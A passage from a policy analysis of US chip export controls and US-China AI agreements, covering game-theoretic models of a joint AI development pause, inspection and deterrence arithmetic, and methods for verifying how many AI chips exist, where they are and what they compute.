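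Chinese law requires some safety work regardless of competition. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their services and pass a security assessment if the services could influence public opinion. The tests concentrate on politically forbidden content, discrimination and privacy rather than on weapons or loss of control. A Chinese developer may therefore do substantial safety work and still score badly on an index designed around catastrophic risks. The race models include only one kind of safety and no regulator that requires every developer to invest in it.

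Developers also have different customers. CNAS, a Washington think tank, observes that government and business buyers tend to be more averse to risk than consumers (CNAS 2026). This gives a developer that sells mainly to large companies a commercial reason to invest in safety, which a developer that gives its weights away may lack. Chinese developers also earn far less than American ones, and a company with little revenue might economise on safety staff even if it could buy all the chips it wanted.

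Timing makes it still harder to isolate the effect of the controls. They began a month before the release of ChatGPT, and almost everything that assessors now measure came later, including the companies' risk frameworks and the Chinese rules on generative AI. There is therefore no baseline from when the same developers had free access to chips. The controls also coincided with a general worsening of relations, which could have increased enmity by itself. The models also predict that a follower might cut corners on safety simply because it is behind, whatever the reason for the gap.

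A comparison among Chinese developers would remove some of these problems. When the remote-access rule starts to apply to existing data centres in February 2027, some developers may lose much of their rented compute, while others that rent less lose little. If the first group then shortened its testing or published fewer results than the second, that would be better evidence than any comparison between American and Chinese developers. It would still not be conclusive, because the companies that rent most, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, are also among the richest and could cut almost anything else before safety tests.

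## When an agreement between unequal parties enforces itself

An agreement enforces itself if each side prefers to join it and then to keep it. Gan uses the leader-and-follower model from the previous section to calculate how long a joint pause in AI development could last and still meet both conditions. That length depends on how much compute the follower has, and a chip control affects the length in two opposite ways.

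### What each side stands to gain

In the proposed agreement, both countries stop research for 36 months on making their AI more capable but continue their safety research, so the capability gap between them stays the same. In Gan's scenario, a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the joint pause cuts this to 2.3 per cent. The low figure depends on the assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced AI can end the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the risk under a 24-month joint pause rises from 7 to 79 per cent.

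The obvious temptation is a breakout, a secret advance by one country while the other keeps to the agreement. Each country therefore faces four possible outcomes:

| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not answer in time | T | 3.2 |
| Both pause | C | 2.5 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | S | 0.6 |

These payoffs assume that each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control in a race or a joint pause. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan chose these inputs for illustration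 and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Because T is above C and R is above S, this is a prisoners' dilemma, and both countries would advance without inspections.

### Deterring a breakout and paying for it

Inspections change the calculation if they expose a breakout early enough. Let m be the number of findings per month that inspectors can expect while a country is cheating, and let w be the response window, the time in which the other country can still answer before it loses its position. If findings arrive at random, the chance that a breakout stays hidden throughout the window is e^(−mw). A hidden breakout pays T. If inspectors find it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up with R. Cheating is therefore worth:

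e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

A country complies if C is at least this much, which requires:

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

With the payoffs above, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A response window of 12 months then requires about 0.032 findings per month, so inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout and would find only 32 per cent of breakouts within the window. That is enough to deter cheating because a cheater loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time and gains only 0.7 if they don't. A government might still reasonably refuse to rely on an agreement under which a breakout would succeed two times in three. Catching nine in ten within the window would require six times as much monitoring.

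Each country must also be willing to pay. If one unit of m costs a country k, joining beats racing as long as C − km is at least R, so the most monitoring it will accept is:

m ≤ (C − R)/k

Gan sets k at 27, which gives a maximum of 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, inspections could still deter a breakout, but they would cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries paying for them. Catching nine in ten breakouts within 12 months would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement.

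### Why the window shrinks

Chips keep arriving during a pause. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats late in the pause can catch up with the halted leader much faster than one that cheats at the start. The response window is the follower's catch-up time minus any delay in the leader's response.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
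|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and the agreement then stops enforcing itself, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspections.

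The date is very sensitive to the cost of monitoring. If the cost halves, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and the agreement can hold until month 31.8. After that, the leader's scheduled restart would come before a cheating follower could catch up, and the model no longer applies. If the cost doubles, the agreement needs a window of 13.79 months and can't start. The last date also moves earlier if the leader is slow to restart its programme, from month 18.9 to 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and to 10.9 if it takes two.

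The countries can also extend the agreement by making cooperation safer. Gan estimates that the agreement could hold until month 25.5 if the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader and inspectors verify this too. A safer pause is worth more to both countries, so they will pay for more monitoring and gain less by cheating.

### Two opposite effects of a chip control

A chip control lengthens the response window because it slows the follower's research. Gan finds that cutting the follower's research speed by 25 per cent raises its initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. The paper gives no new end date for the agreement, but its equations imply that the agreement could hold until about month 24, because the follower's research capacity doubles every year and a 25 per cent cut sets it back five months. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute,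 so a cut of this size requires the follower to lose about 44 per cent of its compute. The controls in the earlier example, which reduce a developer's compute by a third, would extend the agreement by about three and a half months.

Equal compute makes an agreement harder to sustain. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but still lagged by six months, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which rules out an agreement at the baseline cost. At half that cost, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would hold for only about five months.

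The follower in the main example is very weak. Its own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, and it makes most of its progress by absorbing the leader's methods. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has 16 times as much training compute as China. On that estimate, China has about 6 per cent of the American compute, which would give it a quarter of the American research speed. In the closest case that Gan calculates, the follower has 27 per cent of the leader's speed and depends less on the leader's methods. The catch-up time is then 9.1 months, and the agreement holds only until month 8.

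The second effect of a chip control works against the agreement. If the control makes the leader more likely to win a race, the follower has less to lose by cheating. Suppose the leader's expected share of strategic control rises from 50 to 55 per cent. The follower's payoff from racing falls from 1.0 to 0.88. Its payoff from the pause also falls, from 2.5 to 2.32, because Gan assumes that a pause preserves whatever shares the two countries would have in a race. The payoff from a successful breakout stays at 3.2. The follower's gain from cooperating therefore shrinks from 1.5 to 1.44, while the extra payoff from cheating grows from 0.7 to 0.88. The agreement now needs a window of 8.94 months, and the last date falls to month 10.8. If the leader's share is 60 per cent, the last date falls to month 2.9.

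Gan varies compute and shares independently. If the same control cut the follower's speed by 25 per cent and raised the leader's share to 55 per cent, the last date in the equations would be about month 16, earlier than with no control. For the control that cuts the follower's compute by a third, a rise of about two percentage points in the leader's share would cancel the benefit. Nobody has measured how chip controls change either government's expectations of winning, but a two-point effect seems plausible.

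The agreement also depends on a second window, the time the follower has to answer a breakout by the leader, which Gan fixes at 12 months in the main example. If this window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement may hold only until month 12.4. A follower with few chips might have even less time, because it would take longer to rebuild a halted programme. The model leaves out this effect, so it probably makes chip controls look somewhat more helpful to an agreement than they are.

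Limits on the spread of methods would also lengthen the response window. If the follower absorbed the leader's advances half as fast, it would take 14.9 months to catch up, longer than under the 25 per cent cut in research speed. For the purpose of a pause, a leader might therefore gain more from better laboratory security than from a moderate chip control.

### How much depends on the assumptions

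The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates. Gan finds it in every variation with a positive window, and doubling the period of rapid AI progress from 18 to 36 months moves the last date only from month 18.9 to 19.1. But the paper is a single-author preprint written with the help of AI software, and its calibration comes from a scenario.

The payoffs make a much larger difference. In the main example, a race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, half the risk in Gan's scenario. With the risks in Gan's scenario, restarting the race would be so dangerous that the leader would at first prefer to wait, even after discovering a breakout. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is believable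 from the start, but the countries gain so little from a pause that the agreement lasts only a few days at the baseline monitoring cost.

The dates also depend on what counts as a successful breakout. Gan treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes it. But in the same model, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. A breakout is decisive only if the follower can use a temporary lead to secure a lasting advantage, perhaps a military one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that even a large lead in AI would let one country impose its will on a nuclear rival, because that country would have to reduce the damage from retaliation to a tolerable level. If they are right, a breakout is less tempting than Gan assumes, and the agreement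 needs less monitoring.

The length of lead that counts as decisive matters even more when the two countries have equal capability and compute, because either would move ahead on the first day of a breakout. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If a decisive lead takes 12 months, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes 18 months, until month 22.8.

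*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* drops the assumption that both countries always want to cheat, and allows catastrophe to be worse for them than losing the race. It finds four situations. When catastrophe would be harmful enough, both countries pause without any inspections. When it would be somewhat less harmful, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. If the countries are nearly equal and fear each other more than they fear catastrophe, both race. If one is far ahead, it may pause while the other races. The result for near-equals agrees with Gan's, but the first two situations suggest that persuading governments of the danger could partly replace the inspections Gan relies on.

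Even when both of Gan's conditions hold, racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects the other to cheat does no better by pausing alone. The conditions show that an agreement can survive if both sides expect it to, but not how they would come to expect it.

### When the leader is the one to refuse

In Gan's model, the follower is the harder party to satisfy when the leader's share rises, but in another model the leader is. In *Part III* of their reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study agreements that rely on a secure processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip has computed or stop it from running forbidden computations.

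Their model gives each country a value of 1 for keeping the agreement and the current balance of power. Winning a race is worth v, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability p. Otherwise, the country that defects first wins with probability q. Neither side gains by defecting if:

v × (1 − p) × q < 1

With v at 1.5 and p at 10 per cent, the agreement is stable as long as q is below 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie think that verification could be quick enough to keep q below this. If v is 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent, unless the risk of catastrophe is also higher. If p is above 1 − 1/v, nobody would defect even with victory guaranteed. (They give this last threshold as 1/v, which is correct only when v is 2. For a prize worth 4, the risk would have to exceed 75 per cent, and their formula gives 25 per cent.)

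They acknowledge that a government would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, so valuing both outcomes at 0 makes defection look too risky. If losing safely were worth 0.5, the limit on q would fall from 74 per cent to about 61 per cent.

The same calculation shows whether a leader would join. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, from a race, slightly more than it would get from the agreement. The follower, with a 20 per cent chance, expects only 0.27. At these values the leader would refuse and the follower would want to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could offer concessions to make joining worthwhile for the leader, and here they would need to be worth a little over 0.08. A chip control that raised the leader's chance of winning would increase the concession needed.

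The two models' results differ because they assume different payoffs for a follower that joins. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the agreement is worth as much to a weak follower as to a strong leader. In Gan's, the follower's weaker position carries over into the agreement. If Gan's follower had a 45 per cent share in a race but the agreement guaranteed it 50 per cent, the last date would return from month 10.8 to about month 18. The leader's gain from cooperating would fall to 1.38, and its willingness to pay would then limit the monitoring. So the terms of an agreement can offset most of the damage an unequal race does to the follower's incentives, if the leader accepts them.

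Agreements based on special chips can enforce compliance in two ways. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which change a party's incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove some of its options. An agreement that uses the chips only for verification is soft. Either side can quit and use its chips as it likes, so if one defects, the other can respond at once and the first gains little. But both sides would then have large amounts of unrestricted compute, and the race that followed could be very fast.

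When a ruleset is built into the chips, no party can leave overnight, because changing the rules requires signatures from most or all of the parties. But a country might find a way around the rules on its own chips while the rules still restricted its rival's chips. In the model, this risk raises q. Aarne and Petrie think it could make a ruleset unacceptable to major states, although a ruleset would be the more stable choice if even a brief violation could give one side a decisive advantage.

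### Waiting for a better position

So far, each side's bargaining position has been fixed. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) examines what happens when it is about to change. Two states divide something valuable in every period, and either can fight to secure a share of all future periods. Fighting is wasteful, so there is always a division that both would prefer to war. To keep the peace, a rising state must promise the declining state a good share in the future, but both know it will want to renegotiate once it is stronger. If the shift in power in one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states save by not fighting, the declining state fights before the shift happens.

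For example, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake and both states care a great deal about the future, the declining state fights when it expects its chance of victory to fall by more than 25 percentage points. This can happen even if neither side is misinformed, and better intelligence would not prevent the war, because the states fight over what the stronger one will do later.

If Powell's argument applies to chips, Washington would have a reason to press its advantage now if it expected Chinese chips to catch up. The restricted state would also have a reason to wait before signing anything that fixes its position, although this is an inference and not Powell's claim. Suppose a follower with a 45 per cent share in Gan's example expects better domestic chips to raise its share to 50 per cent in two years. Before the cost of monitoring, signing now is worth 2.32 to the follower and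 signing later is worth 2.5. The follower gets only 0.88 if the race is decided before it signs, so waiting is better only if the chance of that is below about 11 per cent. The follower is therefore most tempted to wait while the most dangerous systems still seem several years away, which is also when negotiators would have the most time to prepare an agreement.

The restricted state's expectations could be wrong, since China's share of the world's compute may shrink even as Huawei's output grows. A government that expected this would see itself as the declining side and would have a reason to sign early, or to take more drastic action. Patell and Guest consider whether rivals might attack the United States to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The two governments may also disagree about who is rising, and if each expects its own position to improve, both have a reason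 to delay.

A promise from the stronger side may not solve this. Patell and Guest point out that a penalty such as a large fine or a loss of reputation would hurt the United States today, but might matter little if AI had made the country much richer and more powerful. New leaders or new opportunities might also change its intentions. But the promise doesn't have to be perfect. A rival needs less reassurance if it doubts that AI can bring such dominance or expects to catch up eventually, and it needs that reassurance only until its position improves.

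Powell also discusses a result by James Fearon about concessions that shift power, such as giving up territory. The two sides can make a long series of these concessions without fighting if each one shifts power only slightly, but a large shift can make the process fail. For an agreement on AI, this favours many small changes in each side's capabilities over one large transfer that the other side can't reverse.

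### Repeated dealings and renegotiation

States that expect to deal with each other for years have another reason to comply, because each can punish cheating later. Suppose that, unlike in Gan's model, the same four payoffs recur every year, and a country that cheats gets T once and R in every later year. Complying is better if the chance of the relationship continuing for another year is at least (T − C)/(T − R), or 32 per cent. This is the same as the detection rate needed to deter a breakout in Gan's model, because in both cases the cheater risks falling from C to R.

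But the payoffs can recur only if a breakout doesn't settle the contest. Similarly, Patell and Guest argue that reputation helps hold states accountable only if other states will have later chances to respond. Repeated dealings therefore support an agreement on today's models better than one on systems that could give one side permanent dominance.

Gan's model covers a single review of the agreement, not repeated renewals. At a real review, the parties could respond to the shrinking window by requiring faster detection, restarting development earlier or changing how they share the costs. Changing the cost shares would not help much. In the example where the leader has a 55 per cent share, the agreement would last until about month 12 instead of month 10.8 if the leader paid more than half of the inspection bill. The gain is small because the follower's main problem is the temptation to cheat,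 and the inspection bill is the same whether it cheats or not.

Renegotiation can also weaken deterrence. After inspectors find a breakout, both countries would be better off with a new pause than with a race, so a potential cheater that expects a new pause has less to fear from being caught. If it expects a new deal worth 1.75, halfway between R and C, inspectors would have to catch 48 per cent of breakouts instead of 32 per cent. The required window would rise from 6.89 months to almost 12, and the agreement would hold for only about two weeks.

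Never forgiving a violation is also risky, because a small or accidental one could then end an agreement that both sides still want. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country caught cheating could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections, as long as it had not already gained too large an advantage. In the example, the new deal would still have to leave the cheater worse off for having been caught.

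If the ruleset built into chips expires unless every party signs an update, any party can threaten to let everyone's chips shut down. Aarne and Petrie see some merit in this veto, since a lagging state could use it to demand slower development or a share of the technology. They also warn that a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could refuse to sign and disable its rival's. Letting a single party extend the old rules would remove that threat, but a state could then agree to stricter rules and secretly keep the old ones running in some of its data centres.

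## Verifying compute when one side controls the supply

Inspectors can catch a breakout in time only if they know roughly how many AI chips each side has, where the chips are, who uses them and for what. A gap early in that list weakens the later checks, because even perfect records from one data centre don't help inspectors monitor another they don't know exists. Chip controls give the United States better records of some Chinese chips and make others harder to find.

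*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten checks that could start within about a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms, some many years away. Both papers base their ratings on judgement and published work, without new tests.

| Question | Method | Readiness | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist? | Factory and sales records in a registry | Needs engineering but no new research | Unreported production, older stock |
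| Where are they? | On-site inspection | In use | Staged displays |
| Where are they? | Response-time checks | Prototype | Disconnected chips, distorted timing |
| Who uses them? | Customer checks | In use | Hidden owners |
| For what? | Cloud providers' records | Records exist, audits would be new | Work split among providers |
| For what? | Re-running declared work | Research | Undeclared work |
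| For what? | Metering and guarantees in hardware | Years of development | Tampering, chips without the device |

### How many chips exist

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, so inspectors could in principle follow each AI chip from production to installation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists ways the count could fail, including under-reported output, undeclared machines and chips that disappear in transit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that nobody could build a secret factory for leading chips today. But even well-known factories can escape the count, as no foreign inspectors record what leaves the plants that make Huawei's chips.

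Records of chips already sold are less complete. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (apparently measured in H100-equivalents) can be traced to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belong to China as a whole, and 3.36 million to a mixture of small and unknown owners. They expect more research could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million unaccounted for, which would still be more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of all Chinese compute. Some of the traced chips could also be attributed to the wrong owner, since a smuggled chip may stay in the records under its first buyer's name.

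### Where the chips are

Satellites can find the largest data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, enough power for 10,000 H100s, because a site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. In the single study behind this figure, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if its owner deliberately hides it.

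Because the limit is measured in power, the amount of compute below it grows as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves by about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold 41,000 on the same power in three years. The paper recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, since a state could probably hide several clusters of 5,000 chips and train one model across them.

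At a known site, inspectors can compare serial numbers with sales records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as highly effective, but they also describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that non-working replicas replaced servers that had already gone to China. Inspectors therefore need to check that the machines run. A cheaper option is to pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If the agreement held both sides to the same rules, American companies would presumably have to do the same for Chinese inspectors, which might be hard to get through Congress.

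A chip can also help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a coded message, and the chip replies using a key that only it holds. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. In optical fibre, the limit is nearer 1,000. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion also causes delays. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version already works on the H100 and that a worldwide network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method can't locate chips in a warehouse or on a ship, and it works only if the reference servers can be trusted.

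### Who uses them, and for what

Exporters already check a customer's owners, address and directors against sanctions lists. Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as moderately effective, because a front company's real owner may not appear in any database. They also want cloud providers to report how much compute each large customer has used:

compute used = peak speed per chip × utilisation × time × number of chips

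A thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed perform about 10²⁴ operations. If a compute provider doesn't measure utilisation and assumes 40 per cent when the true figure is 50, its report leaves out a fifth of the work. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

Totals don't show what a customer used the compute for. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power and network data with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone set only a loose limit on hidden work, and that inspectors can tighten that limit by re-running the declared work on their own hardware. However, tiny rounding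 differences normally make an AI model's outputs vary, and a cheater could blame a mismatch on them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes recording enough detail to reproduce an output exactly, so that the check becomes pass or fail.

These methods apply only to chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so a ban on certain uses would require monitoring nearly every relevant cluster.

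A safety commitment may also require proof that a developer ran a particular test. Ansari describes protected areas inside chips, called trusted execution environments, that could certify a test and its result without revealing the model. But on current AI chips, these environments don't support work spread over many chips, which leading models require.

### Guarantees built into the hardware

The secure processor that Aarne and Petrie propose to attach to each AI chip would combine metering, proof and enforcement. Ansari cites an estimate that this kind of mechanism would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to install widely. If serious work began now, the devices might be common between 2032 and 2034. Until then, and for some time afterwards, both sides would own large stocks of chips without them.

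Inspectors would also have to watch production, because a manufacturer could build in a weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking a random sample of finished devices apart. If inspectors sample a share p and a batch contains n compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors sample one device in every thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised device when there are 1,000, but only about a 10 per cent chance when there are 100. Sampling is therefore a useful defence against a secret training programme, which would need many compromised devices. It would almost certainly miss a single compromised device, which might be enough to steal a finished model.

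### What export controls add and what they spoil

Licence applicants tell Washington who is buying, how many chips and for which site. A licence can also require the buyer to accept inspections or keep records, and the remote-access rule makes exporters find out how data centres check their customers. Controls also give legislators a reason to fund detection. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a bill that passed the Senate in May 2026 would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test methods that a later AI agreement could use.

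But strict export controls leave fewer sales to record. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. Washington gets no sales record when a Chinese company buys from Huawei instead, and it may get a false one when the company buys smuggled chips. The records for rented chips belong to foreign operators.

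Smuggled chips are another problem for any agreement that begins with declarations. A Chinese company that declared them would be giving the US government evidence against its suppliers and itself. The United States could offer an amnesty, which would make the count more accurate but reward the smuggling that the controls are meant to stop.

Undeclared chips matter more when the declared stock is small. Suppose the leader declares 100 units of compute and the follower declares 20, and inspectors could miss 10 units on either side. Those 10 units are 10 per cent of the leader's declared stock but 50 per cent of the follower's. The leader's declared advantage is 5 to 1. It grows to 5.5 to 1 if the leader hides 10 units, and shrinks to 3.3 to 1 if the follower does. If export controls cut the follower's declared stock to 10 units but left its hidden stock alone, the possible error would rise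 to 100 per cent of the declared stock.

ChinaTalk's estimates from April 2026 imply that if Chinese companies declared their legal imports and Chinese-made chips but not their smuggled ones, the undeclared stock would be about 33 per cent of the declared stock. At the ends of ChinaTalk's range for smuggling, it would be 14 or 99 per cent. The same number of chips would add only about 3 per cent to the stock of the five largest American cloud companies.

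The follower has its own reason to worry if inspectors' errors are proportional to the stock. If the leader declares 100 units and the follower 20, inspectors with a 5 per cent error could miss 5 of the leader's units and only 1 of the follower's. The leader's 5 hidden units would equal a quarter of the follower's declared stock. Only the absolute number matters for a banned training run, because the same number of hidden units can do the same work in either country.

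### Distrust on both sides

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The regulator cited American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had this technology, and noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips (TRT World, 2025). Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* connects the complaint to the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced that May. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors (Qian, 2025).

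The Chinese worry is more reasonable about future chips than about the H20. Eastland reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of detecting diverted chips, which could be inspections, software or hardware. *5G CATS* (2026) would go beyond detection. It proposes an additional chip that would check a device's location and act against devices that break the rules. Ansari thinks that many states would find remote shutdown unacceptable if one government controlled it.

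Buyers also can't easily know what their chips can already do. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's claim that Nvidia staff told him tracking was feasible. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. If he is right, Chinese buyers have some reason to discount what the industry says in public.

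American officials doubt that China would declare its chips honestly. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports a House committee's conclusion that DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips. The committee wants tighter controls, so it is not a neutral source, but criminal charges against alleged smugglers make the general concern plausible. The United States also lacks a precise figure to check a Chinese declaration against. ChinaTalk's high estimate of China's total compute in April 2026 was more than two and a half times its low estimate, and any declaration between the two would have been credible.

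China would have trouble checking American declarations as well. American companies publish a good deal about their spending, but Epoch AI has matched only 15 per cent of the world's AI chips to particular buildings. The best place to count American chips is TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, would be unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

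### Why proof can give away secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why more inspection often fails to remedy distrust. An agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but the same access can help the inspecting state fight or outcompete the state it inspects. In their model, the inspecting state rewards the other for not arming, but will abandon the agreement if it could get more from a conflict. Military information would help it in a conflict, so the more it gathers, the smaller the reward it is willing to give.

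A simplified version shows how this can rule out an agreement. Suppose the inspected state receives a reward worth 40 for complying, loses it if caught cheating, and expects to gain 20 by cheating. It complies only if the reward multiplied by the chance of detection is at least 20. Now suppose what inspectors learn reduces the reward. If inspections reveal few secrets, limited ones reduce the reward by 5 and full ones by 10. If they reveal many, the reductions are 15 and 30.

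| Inspections | Chance of detection | Expected penalty, no secrets revealed | Few secrets revealed | Many secrets revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only espionage | 20% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Limited | 60% | 24 | 21 | 15 |
| Full | 100% | 40 | 30 | 10 |

If inspections reveal many secrets, no level of access works, and full inspections deter cheating less than limited ones do.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three historical cases. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union likewise covered weapons that each side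 could monitor from outside.

Outsiders can see large data centres, as they can warships, but what happens inside a data centre is harder to separate from other secrets. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence work and the military. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and where the bottlenecks are.

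Under chip controls, even a simple inventory is sensitive. A list of China's chips by type and purchase date would show Washington which smuggling routes had worked, how well Chinese factories were doing and where a new control would hurt most. An American inventory would be less useful to China in this way, because China controls few of the inputs to chipmaking. The side with less compute would therefore have to reveal more to a government trying to limit its supply. A promise not to use inspection data for export enforcement could help, but American officials who saw evidence of smuggling would be under pressure to act on it.

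### Ways to reveal less

Daley proposes sending the data to a neutral technical secretariat run jointly by both governments. It would receive narrow reports on chip use, compare them with inventories, and ask for access only when something looked wrong. The inspected side could check what the secretariat had collected, kept and passed on. Daley calls this "filterability" and says that nobody has shown it can work against a state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but a long series of individually harmless reports could still reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if a rival analysed them later with better AI.

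A secretariat would also need devices that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. The gateway wouldn't detect undeclared clusters.

For devices on the chips themselves, Aarne and Petrie consider three approaches:

- The two sides could review an existing design. This is quick, but a subtle weakness may be impossible to spot afterwards. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards in this way.
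- They could design a new device together and justify each choice to one another, which would make it harder to hide a weakness.
- Each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. The cost of the security measures might rise from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost.

The last approach suits a world with two blocs that distrust each other, but both processors would have to sit inside a tamper-proof case that both sides trust. One solution is to nest several cases, each from a different bloc. Aarne and Petrie regard physical protection as a less mature science than cryptography, so the case may be the hardest part to agree on. A lock that either processor can trigger might also revive the Chinese fear of remote shutdown, unless the design stopped the foreign processor from receiving outside commands.

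Even with better technology, the parties would still have to agree on how much certainty is enough. Daley recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. They failed to agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects similar arguments over compute, in which fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and opponents use the doubt to demand more access.

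Joint experiments could at least establish what each method detects and what it reveals before governments take fixed positions. Scientists from many countries spent two decades on such work before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants much shorter rounds for AI, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. American export rules could hinder these experiments too. They cover technology for advanced chips as well as the chips themselves, so American engineers might need a licence to work on a shared security device with Chinese colleagues.

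## Offering access to chips in exchange for safety commitments

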